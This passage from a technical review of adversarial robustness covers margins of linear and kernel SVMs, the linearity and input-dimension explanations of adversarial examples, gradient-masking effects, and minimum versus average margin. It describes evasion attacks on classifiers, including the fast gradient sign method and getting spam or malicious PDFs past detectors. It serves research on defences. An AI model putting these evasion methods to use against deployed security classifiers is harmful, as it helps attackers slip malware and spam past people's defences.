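A margin of 0.1 in the mapped space therefore guarantees that no change to the input smaller than about 0.1σ will cause an error. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues went further, claiming that for kernels that depend only on distance, the worst change to an input within a given distance has exactly the same effect on the score as the worst move of the matching size in the mapped space.

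Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) refute the claim with a counterexample in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*. A Gaussian kernel maps every input to a vector of length 1. Let the weight vector w be the image of an input x. Leaving out the intercept, the score of x is then 1, the highest any input can have, so no change to x can raise it. But moving the image of x freely in the mapped space by a distance s can raise the score to 1 + s. The faulty proof assumed that the images of inputs come arbitrarily close to every vector in the mapped space, which is impossible if they all have the same length.

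Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi point out that the other results in the paper do not rely on this claim. The guarantee also holds without it, because a prediction that withstands every move in the mapped space also withstands the moves that inputs can produce. But a small margin in the mapped space does not prove that an adversarial example is nearby, since the move that crosses the boundary may not correspond to any input. Researchers therefore have to verify the robustness of a kernel SVM separately. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) reports that the existing verification method often performs poorly with nonlinear kernels, and proposes an improved one.

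### Matching the classifier to the attack

If the designer knows which norm measures the attacker's changes, they can choose the penalty to suit it. By the theorem of Xu and colleagues, the matching penalty is the dual norm of w. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) apply this to security software in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. Spammers try to change as few words as possible, so their changes are measured by the sum of the absolute changes to each feature, and the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight. This penalty makes the weights more even, so the attacker has to change many features. The standard SVM suits attacks measured by the Euclidean norm. Against small changes to every feature, the right penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero.

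Demontis and colleagues tested SVMs with five penalties on spam emails, described by the presence or absence of 200 terms, and on PDF files, described by 114 keyword counts. In each case they trained on 500 examples and attacked the malicious examples in a separate test set. The SVM that penalized the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more words or added more keywords, and they conclude that such classifiers can be drastically more secure than standard SVMs. This fits the finding by Biggio and colleagues that malicious PDF files could easily get past a standard linear SVM. However, the procedure for choosing C favoured evenly distributed weights as well as accuracy, so the tuning itself favoured security against this type of attack.

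A classifier with evenly spread weights is slower and needs more memory than one with many zero weights. Demontis and colleagues therefore also tried penalizing a mixture of the largest absolute weight and the sum of absolute weights, which gave much sparser classifiers with reasonable security. On a single image, a handwritten 9 that the attacker tried to pass off as an 8, the standard SVM did better against Euclidean changes and the SVM with evenly spread weights did better against sparse ones, as the theory predicts.

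Another option is to alter the input before it reaches the classifier. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, use the sparsity of natural data to preprocess a linear classifier's input and weaken attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. They support this defense with a theoretical analysis and experiments on MNIST.

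Attacks can also differ in size from one training point to another, for instance when some measurements are less reliable. Salehi and Hassibi define a robust max-margin classifier that gives each point its own ε in the constraint above, so points that can move further must lie further from the boundary. In the two-point example, suppose the positive point can move by 2 and the negative point cannot move. The boundary shifts from the midpoint to a distance of 3.5 from the positive point and 1.5 from the negative one, so that both are at least 1.5 away after the worst move. In simulations with 100 training points, 40% of them perturbed, this classifier made fewer errors on new data than the ordinary SVM when the perturbations were large, and about as many when they were small. Using the classifier requires knowing how far each point may have moved.

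Li and colleagues define a robust SVM for attacks in other norms. It minimizes ½‖w‖² subject to

y·(w·x) ≥ 1 + ε·(dual norm of w) for every training point.

This amounts to replacing each training point with the region the attacker can reach from it, which is a cube for the largest-coordinate norm, and finding the hard-margin SVM for those regions. The result approaches the standard SVM as ε approaches zero, and it approaches the classifier with the largest margin in the attacker's norm as ε approaches that margin.

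*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives a small example with two positive points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a boundary that must pass through the origin. The standard SVM's weights point along (2, 1), and its minimum margin is 0.56 in the Euclidean norm and 0.42 in the largest-coordinate norm. The SVM trained to be robust to changes of up to 0.25 per coordinate has weights along (1, 0) and a minimum margin of 0.5 in both norms, so it is more robust than the standard SVM to changes bounded per coordinate but less robust to changes bounded in Euclidean length.

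Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial logistic regression converges in direction to this robust SVM for any constant step size, if the data remain separable under the attack. Li and colleagues had needed step sizes that become exponentially small as the number of inputs grows. Convergence is very slow. The error in direction after t steps shrinks like (log log t)/(log t), and the two-point data set shows that no better general rate is possible. By that formula, the error there is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The training loss can also rise repeatedly, no matter how long training continues. But the robust SVM is itself a convex optimization problem, so for a linear classifier one can solve it directly instead of using gradient descent.

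## Linearity, input dimension and the size of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, and the output of a linear function of many inputs is easy to shift. Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks. The linearity argument starts from a linear classifier, where it follows from the distance formula for the largest-coordinate norm.

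### Many small changes that add up

If an attacker may change each of a classifier's d inputs by up to ε, the best attack moves the score by

ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε·m·d,

where m is the average absolute weight. No single input changes by more than ε, however many there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to d if m stays the same. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 0.78 for an MNIST digit with 784 inputs, and by about 150 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that even a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. They compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds only to the faint pattern that matches its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

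To attack a neural network in the same way, they compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and take one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss at x).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It treats the loss as linear around x and makes the best attack on that approximation. For logistic regression, the resulting step is exactly the worst perturbation of size ε, because the loss depends on x only through the score. The gradient of the loss is therefore a multiple of w at every input, with the same signs for all inputs of one class. A linear SVM has the same worst perturbation, but an attacker has to use the gradient of the score, because the hinge loss has zero gradient at every point that scores above 1.

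In a network, the gradient can change over the course of a step, so a single long step might fail. It usually succeeds, which Goodfellow and colleagues take as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. They point out that designers chose many common network components for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes training easier. They also tested two simpler models on images designed to fool a network. When the network and a softmax regression both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a network of radial basis functions, which is far from linear, the figure was 54.3%. This supports their view that networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. The success of a single step is weaker support, because a direction can stay harmful over that distance even if the network's response isn't proportional to the size of the step.

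### Gradients that grow with the size of the image

The argument assumes that the average weight stays the same as the number of inputs, d, grows. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues correct this assumption. Before training, programmers usually set a neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and the sum of the absolute weights grows in proportion to √d instead of d. For normally distributed weights with variance 1/d, the sum is about 22 for 784 inputs and about 310 for the 224 × 224 photograph.

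Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in most standard feedforward networks at initialization, almost regardless of architecture. They assume ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones on unchanged. They also assume that half of them are inactive, independently of the weights, and that the weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron.

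The proof expresses the derivative of the output with respect to one pixel as a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, where each active path contributes the product of its weights. When this sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the products of different paths average to zero. Each neuron on a path contributes a factor of 2/(number of inputs), times ½ for the chance that it is active. In a fully connected network, the number of paths cancels all of these factors except the one for the input layer, which leaves 1/d, so the derivative for each pixel has a typical size of 1/√d. The Euclidean norm of the gradient therefore does not depend on d, and the sum of its absolute values grows like √d.

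The Euclidean norm of the gradient stays constant, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to Euclidean attacks also grows like √d, because they let the permitted length of the perturbation grow with the image. Changing every pixel by the same visible amount produces a perturbation whose Euclidean length is proportional to √d, so a perturbation of fixed length would become fainter in larger images.

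These theorems cover only untrained networks, and the evidence for trained ones is experimental. To a first approximation, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with various gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training, and tested them with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. The average gradient norm predicted vulnerability about equally well for all the training methods. Penalizing the gradient also gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training against a multi-step attack. This is strong evidence for the gradient-norm account, at least for changes too small to see.

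They then enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks on each size. The sum of the absolute gradient values grew in proportion to √d, as it does before training, and vulnerability rose while accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and almost removed it at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. As training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, so a network's gradients on its training data can make it look safer than it is.

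Copied pixels add no information, so the data alone don't make the larger networks more vulnerable. A classifier could average each block of copies and then classify the image as before. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, adversarial training has much the same effect as shrinking the images back to their original size.

Later theorems about random networks compare the size of the gradient with the score. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) considers networks whose layers become much narrower from input to output. For most of them, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step is enough for two-layer networks.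 For inputs of length √d, the score and the Euclidean norm of the gradient both stay of constant size as d grows, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of constant length therefore cancels the score, and the ratio of its length to the input's length shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Bubeck and colleagues present this as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for fully connected networks with more layers, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends this work to convolutional networks. But a random network is untrained. Its weights have no relation to the input, so the terms of w·x have random signs and mostly cancel, which keeps its scores small. An attacker can choose the signs so that all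 the changes push the score toward the other class.

### The score grows too

The main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) is that the score w·x is also a sum of d terms. Training is supposed to align the weights with the data, which keeps these terms from cancelling. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as d grows, the score and the attacker's effect on it both grow in proportion to d. Their ratio stays the same, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

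Tanay and Griffin tested this with two linear SVMs that told 3s from 7s in MNIST. One used the ordinary 28 × 28 pixel images and the other used versions enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation, both with a little random noise added. Each SVM had an error rate of 2.7%. They then moved the test digits along the weight vector, far enough for 99% of them to be misclassified. This took a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The change needed to fool the classifier therefore looks just as strong in the large images as in the small ones, even though the large images have 51 times as many inputs.

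The form of the SVM solution explains this result. Its weight vector is a combination of training images, so two pixels that are identical in every training image receive identical weights. If the images are enlarged by replacing each pixel with k copies, the SVM divides the original weight equally among the copies. The sum of the absolute weights stays the same, so the classifier can tolerate the same change per pixel. The Euclidean distance to the boundary grows by a factor of √k. With k = 51, this predicts a length of 33 for the large digits, close to the 31 that Tanay and Griffin found by interpolation.

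Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got the opposite result with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, probably because their networks started from random weights. Copies of the same pixel then begin with unrelated weights, and ordinary training does not make those weights equal.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the two classes perfectly, including on new images. Its weights were close to zero on the left and about equal on the right. Moving an image along the weight vector to the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it the same distance again produces an ordinary image of the other class. An attacker has to change every pixel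 in the right half by 0.5, a Euclidean length of about 35, before the classifier gives a different answer, and by then a person would also be unsure of the class.

Tanay and Griffin admit that this problem is very artificial, but it still refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. It does not refute their more cautious claim that a linear model with enough inputs can have them.

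### Inputs that add little signal

Whether more inputs make a linear classifier easier to fool depends on how much each input helps to distinguish the classes. Suppose the boundary lies midway between the two classes, and let sᵢ be the amount by which a typical positive example differs from the midpoint in input i. Its score is then w₁s₁ + … + w_d·s_d. An attack that changes every input by ε brings it to the boundary when

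ε = (w₁s₁ + … + w_d·s_d) / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

If each weight has the same sign as its signal sᵢ, the right-hand side is an average of the signal sizes, with inputs counting for more if their weights are larger. Adding inputs with the same signal leaves this average unchanged, as with the enlarged digits. In the half-black, half-white problem, all the weight is on inputs with a signal of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 however large the images are. Adding inputs with a weaker signal lowers the average if the classifier gives them weight. If the weights are unrelated to the signals, as in a random network, the terms in the numerator mostly cancel and the tolerated change is smaller still.

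A hard-margin SVM gives weight to weak inputs. Suppose it is trained on two points, x in the positive class and −x in the negative class. The first coordinate of x is 1, and all the others are 0.05. The SVM's weight vector points along x.

| Number of weak inputs | Euclidean distance to the boundary | Tolerated change in every input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
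| 10,000 | 5.10 | 0.05 |

The SVM uses the weak inputs because they enlarge the Euclidean margin, but the change it tolerates in every input falls to about a twentieth of its original value. A classifier that used only the first input would tolerate a change of 1 in every row, although its Euclidean distance would also stay at 1.

Real photographs fall between copied pixels and weak inputs, since a larger image adds both redundancy and fine detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side to avoid artificial enlargement. They trained 192 networks on three tasks, with four architectures and several defences, and measured the average squared change per pixel that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images. For the most robust network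 at each size, the required change fell about sixfold from the smallest to the largest food images, and more than twentyfold when the task was to identify which AI system had generated an image.

Since these are squared changes, the typical change per pixel shrank by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4.8. If the score had stayed constant and the gradient had grown like √d, the factor would have been 6.25. The comparison is rough because the most robust network sometimes differed between sizes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues, which fits both the formula above and the large effect in identifying generators. They leave open whether the data or the network architecture is the main cause.

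### The ratio of score to gradient

Tanay and Griffin's objection applies to the whole gradient-norm account. An attacker has to cancel the classifier's score, so a steep gradient is dangerous only if the score is not correspondingly large.

The hard-margin SVM shows this most clearly. Its Euclidean gradient is already as small as the required training scores allow, yet the linear SVMs in the attacks on digits and PDF files were easy to fool, including some that were probably hard-margin or close to it. This suggests that vulnerability does not come from gradients steeper than the task requires. Reducing the gradient further would also reduce the training scores, and robustness depends on the score divided by the dual norm of the gradient. For a linear classifier, this ratio is the distance to the boundary, so the gradient-norm and margin accounts describe the same quantity, though the gradient-norm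 account covers only its denominator. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists local linearity, closeness to the boundary and large gradients as separate explanations.

The best recent evidence for the gradient-norm account comes from neural networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an ImageNet classifier on unaltered images only, penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the gradient of its loss with respect to the input. The classifier labeled 51.58% of images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255. Adversarial training reached 56.12% but required more computation, and ordinary training reached 0%.

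Earlier attempts to use such a penalty on ImageNet had given poor or inconclusive results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference to the activation functions. With ReLUs, whose gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off, the penalty sharply reduced accuracy on unperturbed images and barely improved robustness. After they replaced the ReLUs with smooth functions, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. This makes sense if the gradient at an image is useful only when it also describes the function nearby.

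The penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, which depends on the score as well as on the score's gradient. For a network with several classes, the loss gradient combines the gradients of the class scores, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns to the wrong classes. It can therefore be small either because the scores change slowly or because the network is very confident. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the total probability of error appears to control its size. The close relationship they found between loss gradients and vulnerability is therefore partly a relationship between scores and vulnerability.

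Confidence can also make the loss gradient a misleading guide to robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an ordinary network on 10,000 images with a ten-step gradient attack. The attack failed on about 25 of them, which had an average loss gradient of 0.030, compared with 3,021 for the images on which it succeeded. A stronger set of attacks fooled the network on every image, including those 25. In an adversarially trained network of the same type, the images that resisted the ten-step attack had a much larger average gradient of 11.78, yet the network classified 34.96% of all the images correctly under the stronger attacks.

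*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an extreme case in networks trained on voting data. Their outputs were often exactly 0 and 1, and floating-point rounding then made the gradients zero. Attacks that followed the gradient failed, although the networks were no more secure, and the attacks worked again with a different loss function.

### Flat regions in a kernel SVM

The gradient of a kernel SVM's score can itself be close to zero, even without rounding. With the RBF kernel, e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the score is an intercept plus a weighted sum of kernel terms, one for each support vector. Each term shrinks with distance from its support vector, and a larger γ makes it shrink faster. Far from all the support vectors, every term is tiny, so the score is almost flat.

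Take a hard-margin SVM with γ = 0.5 and two training points on a line, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 10. Its score is, to a very good approximation,

f(x) = e^(−x²/2) − e^(−(x − 10)²/2),

and its boundary is at 5.

| Input x | Size of the gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |

The input at 4.5 is by far the closest to an error, but its gradient is about 3,000 times smaller than the gradient at 1. Dividing the score by the gradient can also give a poor estimate of the distance. At 0 the score is 1 and the gradient is almost zero, so the ratio is enormous, although the true distance is 5. For a curved classifier, the guarantee proved by Petersen and Zech requires a bound on how fast the score changes anywhere on the way to the boundary, which the gradient at the starting point does not provide.

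In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied how this affects attacks. They trained RBF SVMs on the MNIST and USPS handwritten digit datasets and the Spambase email dataset. They counted an attack as successful if gradient descent on the score produced an error within 30 steps. The table compares the smallest and largest γ for one attack on each dataset.

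| Attack | γ | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 to 4 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% |
| MNIST, 3 to 4 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% |
| USPS, 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 99.2% | 100% |
| USPS, 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| Spambase, legitimate to spam | 0.2 | 91.3% | 61.7% |
| Spambase, legitimate to spam | 100 | 91.4% | 9.9% |

The SVMs with a large γ look much more robust and are just as accurate. Han and Rubinstein also changed C between some of these models, but found that it had much less influence than γ. Linear SVMs on MNIST failed under every attack, and smaller changes were enough to fool those with a larger C.

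Han and Rubinstein attribute the failures of gradient descent to the gap between the classes. When the kernel is narrow compared with the distance between support vectors of opposite classes, gradient descent moves the input away from the support vectors of its own class but not necessarily towards those of the other class, so the input can end up in the flat region between them. The share of support vectors with an opposing support vector within a distance of 2/√γ predicted the success rate of attacks fairly well.

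An experiment with all ten MNIST digits shows that the low success rates can be misleading. With γ = 0.5, gradient descent fooled the SVM on only about 24% of the images. It lowered the leading class's score, but the runner-up's score often fell too, so their order did not change. Han and Rubinstein then followed the gradient of the ratio of the leading score to the runner-up's score. The success rate rose to 100%, with absolute changes that added up to about 18 per image, roughly as much as a linear SVM required. Adversarial examples therefore existed for the images on which the first attack had failed, but that attack had searched in the wrong direction. Biggio and colleagues had seen a similar effect when their mimicry term made an RBF SVM easier to evade.

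The same caution applies to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that RBF networks resist adversarial examples. They attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method, and it had an error rate of 55.4%, with low confidence in its wrong answers. A single gradient step is a weak test of a model with flat regions, so the error rate could be higher under a stronger attack.

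The improved search works best when both scores are positive. On USPS, where the runner-up's score was always negative, it succeeded on only 71.2% of the images. With two classes it is useless, because one score is always minus the other and their ratio never changes. Han and Rubinstein's two-class results therefore do not show how many of the surviving inputs were far from the boundary. Nonlinear SVMs have no simple formula for the perturbation like the one for linear SVMs, so *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022) turns the search into a system of equations that standard numerical methods can solve.

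## The smallest distance against the typical distance

The hard-margin SVM maximizes the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training points, and its objective doesn't include the distances of the other points. An attacker can start from any input, so one explanation of the SVM's vulnerability to adversarial examples is that it maximizes the wrong quantity, the smallest distance instead of the typical one.

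Maximizing the smallest distance to the boundary can make the typical distance much smaller. Suppose the positive class has 49 points at (10, 0) and one at (0, 1), and the negative class consists of their mirror images through the origin. The hard-margin SVM has an intercept of zero by symmetry, so it needs 10w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are (0.1, 1). All 100 points then have a margin score of exactly 1 and lie 0.995 from the boundary. With weights (1, 1) instead, the points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) are slightly closer to the boundary, at 0.71, but the other 98 are 7.07 away.

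| Classifier | Weights | Margin of the 2 odd points | Margin of the other 98 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin SVM | (0.1, 1) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Compromise | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 7.07 | 6.94 |
| Nearest-centroid | (9.8, 0.02) | 0.002 | 10.00 | 9.80 |

The nearest-centroid classifier puts its boundary midway between the two class means, perpendicular to the line joining them. If the classes are equally large, no linear classifier has a larger average margin. The intercept cancels in the average, leaving w·(difference between the means)/(2‖w‖), which is largest when w points along the difference.

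A soft-margin SVM can produce all three boundaries. In this example, any C of 0.5 or more gives the first, C = 0.05 gives the second, and C = 0.0001 gives the third. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) proves that when the classes are the same size and C is small enough, the weight vector points exactly along the difference between the class means. On separable data, lowering C therefore moves an SVM from the largest minimum margin towards the largest average margin.

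### How the average margin falls during training

Wu and Yu looked for this conflict in real data. They trained a logistic regression by gradient descent to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST. It reached zero training error, so by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues it had to approach the hard-margin SVM. Its minimum margin kept rising towards the SVM's, but its average margin dropped sharply after the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and kept falling. The histogram of margins shifted towards the boundary until it resembled the SVM's.

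If training starts from zero weights, every point has the same influence on the first step. With equally large classes, that step makes w point along the difference between the class means, as in the nearest-centroid classifier. This direction has the largest average margin. Later in training, the points nearest the boundary have the most influence. The average margin must therefore end lower than it was after the first step, unless the SVM and the nearest-centroid classifier coincide. In the 100-point example, it would fall from 9.80 to 0.995.

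They coincide on some data. Without the two odd points, for instance, both classifiers have weights along (1, 0). Wu and Yu mention highly symmetric data sets as a case where the conflict disappears, and claim only that some tension shows up in real data.

The average margin would also be a poor target by itself. Suppose one class has 51 points and the other has 49. Moving the boundary away from the larger class by a distance t adds t to 51 margins and subtracts t from 49, so the average rises by 0.02t. The average can rise without limit, even though the classifier ends up putting every input in the larger class. Carmichael and Marron show that soft-margin SVMs behave similarly when the classes are unequal in size and C is very small. The direction of w is reasonable, but the intercept puts the boundary beyond the entire smaller class.

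### Robust accuracy and the distribution of margins

Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of points whose margin exceeds ε, so it depends on the whole distribution of margins. The minimum margin is only the ε at which robust accuracy first drops below 100%. If the classifier makes no errors, the average margin is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, so it weights robustness to very large perturbations as heavily as robustness to small ones.

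In the 100-point example, the best classifier depends on the size of the attack.

| Classifier | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin SVM | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Compromise | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Nearest-centroid | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Against attacks of size 0.9, only the SVM classifies all 100 points correctly, a gain of two points. At size 2, it misclassifies all 100. Whether the SVM is a bad choice therefore depends on how large the attacks are and how much the two unusual points matter.

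Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, propose comparing classifiers by their whole robustness curves. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that these curves can cross. For any two disjoint sets of attack sizes, there are data and two classifiers such that the first is more robust at every size in one set and the second at every size in the other.

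They found crossings in practice as well. Among four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, adversarial training had the lowest error rate, 38%, when the attacker could change each pixel value by 1 level out of 255. At 8 levels it had the highest, 92%, compared with 73% for another method. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the attack size around the value used in a standard benchmark. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the Euclidean ranking.

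For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, because every distance is a score divided by the same dual norm. But the scale factor differs between classifiers, so two curves may cross in one norm and not in another, as Risse and colleagues point out.

### Estimated distances in neural networks

Wu and Yu argue that neural networks have the same problem as the SVM. Exact distances are impractical to compute for a network, so they estimated them. For each image, they measured the gap between the winning score and each rival score, and searched about 50,000 random nearby inputs for the point where that gap had the steepest gradient. They then divided each gap by the steepest gradient they found and took the smallest result. If the search finds the true steepest gradient nearby, the estimate cannot exceed the real distance.

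By this measure, the minimum margin rose and the average margin fell in both training and test images from CIFAR-10 for logistic regression, a one-hidden-layer network, and a convolutional network. Wu and Yu report the same pattern for the three corresponding models on MNIST.

This evidence is weaker than the result for 0s and 1s, where the distances were exact. The estimate falls whenever the network becomes steeper somewhere near an image, even if the boundary has not moved. The minimum and average margins can also move in opposite directions without any trade-off when the network misclassifies some images, because the minimum margin is then negative. If it is −2 and every distance halves, it rises to −1, while a positive average falls by half. This could have happened on CIFAR-10, where the network with one hidden layer misclassified 46% of the test images.

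The average distance also falls when measured with a different method. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation until the prediction changes. The perturbation it finds is at least as long as the true distance, so any error is an overestimate, whereas a lower bound can only underestimate.

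Mickisch and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The average distance from an image to the decision boundary was tiny before training, jumped during the first epoch, and then declined without returning to that peak. It was about the same for training and test images. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. They say they have no clear explanation for the decline, which continued while test error was still improving. Their results support the claim that ordinary training brings the boundary closer to typical images, but not the further claim that a rising minimum margin is responsible.

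### Rewarding a larger average margin

If a small average margin makes networks vulnerable, training them to have a larger one should help. Wu and Yu tested this by adding two terms to the ordinary training loss. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier acting on features computed by the earlier layers, and the first term favors a larger gap between its score for an image's true class and its score for the highest-scoring other class. The second term keeps the layers' weight matrices close to orthogonal, which limits how far a change to the image can move the features. A gap in feature space then guarantees some distance in the input space.

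The reward stops growing once the gap reaches a fixed cap, so that a few images far from the boundary do not dominate the average. The method still uses feature-space margins as a stand-in for distances between images. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) studies when this is justified. It uses the term "margin consistency" for networks in which the images closest to the boundary in feature space are also the closest in input space.

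The table gives results on MNIST under a Euclidean attack that follows the gradient of the loss for 1,000 steps. The "Lipschitz" method limits how fast the network's output can change but does not reward larger gaps.

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Standard | 98.24% | 49.23% | 5.06% | 0.80 |
| One hidden layer | Lipschitz | 95.99% | 80.62% | 34.07% | 1.36 |
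| One hidden layer | Average margin | 96.01% | 81.01% | 38.44% | 1.41 |
| Convolutional | Standard | 99.14% | 90.48% | 87.52% | 1.01 |
| Convolutional | Lipschitz | 99.29% | 87.83% | 26.96% | 1.34 |
| Convolutional | Average margin | 99.25% | 97.60% | 97.33% | 1.40 |

For the network with one hidden layer, robustness and average margin rise together, as Wu and Yu predict. Most of the improvement in robustness comes from limiting how fast the output changes. For perturbations of size 2, this alone raises robust accuracy by 29 points, and rewarding the gap adds another four. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 0.4, limiting the rate of change raised the same type of network's robust accuracy from 9.95% to 32.62%, and rewarding the gap raised it to 35.67%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about four points.

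The figures for the convolutional networks are inconsistent. If 87.52% of the images survive every perturbation up to length 2, then their margins all exceed 2, and the average over all images must be at least about 1.75, but the table gives 1.01. For the network trained with the average-margin reward, the average would have to be at least 1.95, but the table gives 1.40. Either the distance estimates are far too low or the attack missed many adversarial examples. If accurate, the figures would also contradict the view they are supposed to support, because the standard network has the smallest average margin of the three but is more than three times as robust at size 2 as the Lipschitz network.

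Results from other standard MNIST networks suggest that the attack was too weak. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) reports an attack that searches for the shortest successful perturbation. On 1,000 correctly classified digits, the perturbations it found had an average Euclidean length of 0.96. At most 48% of those digits can lie more than 2 from the boundary, since otherwise the average would be higher. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that another plain network kept 40.4% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.07. The Euclidean length of such a change is at most 0.07 × 28 = 1.96, so that network's robust accuracy at size 2 is at most 40.4%.

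These networks may differ from the one Wu and Yu trained, whose architecture comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). That paper reports Euclidean attacks on MNIST that caused digits to be misclassified as chosen classes, with changes that were almost always invisible.

The shape of the curve is also suspicious, because robust accuracy for the standard convolutional network falls only from 90.48% at size 1 to 88.72% at 1.5 and 87.52% at 2. Near-zero gradients can cause such a plateau by limiting the attack's progress, which is how *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) explains the slow decline of an adversarially trained MNIST network. Wu and Yu found that extra steps changed little, but this does not rule out vanished gradients, since extra steps would not help in that case. Rewarding large gaps between scores might make the problem worse, because the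 loss gradient shrinks as a network becomes more confident.

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, so the 87.52% and 97.33% figures are best disregarded until someone repeats the test with stronger attacks. The results for the network with one hidden layer are more believable because its robust accuracies imply an average margin of at least 0.80, which matches the table.

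In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) work with distances in input space rather than feature space. For each image, they search for the shortest perturbation that fools the network and train on the loss at that point, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. The attack size therefore varies by image. They report that the method works on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Alternatives to the SVM that use every point

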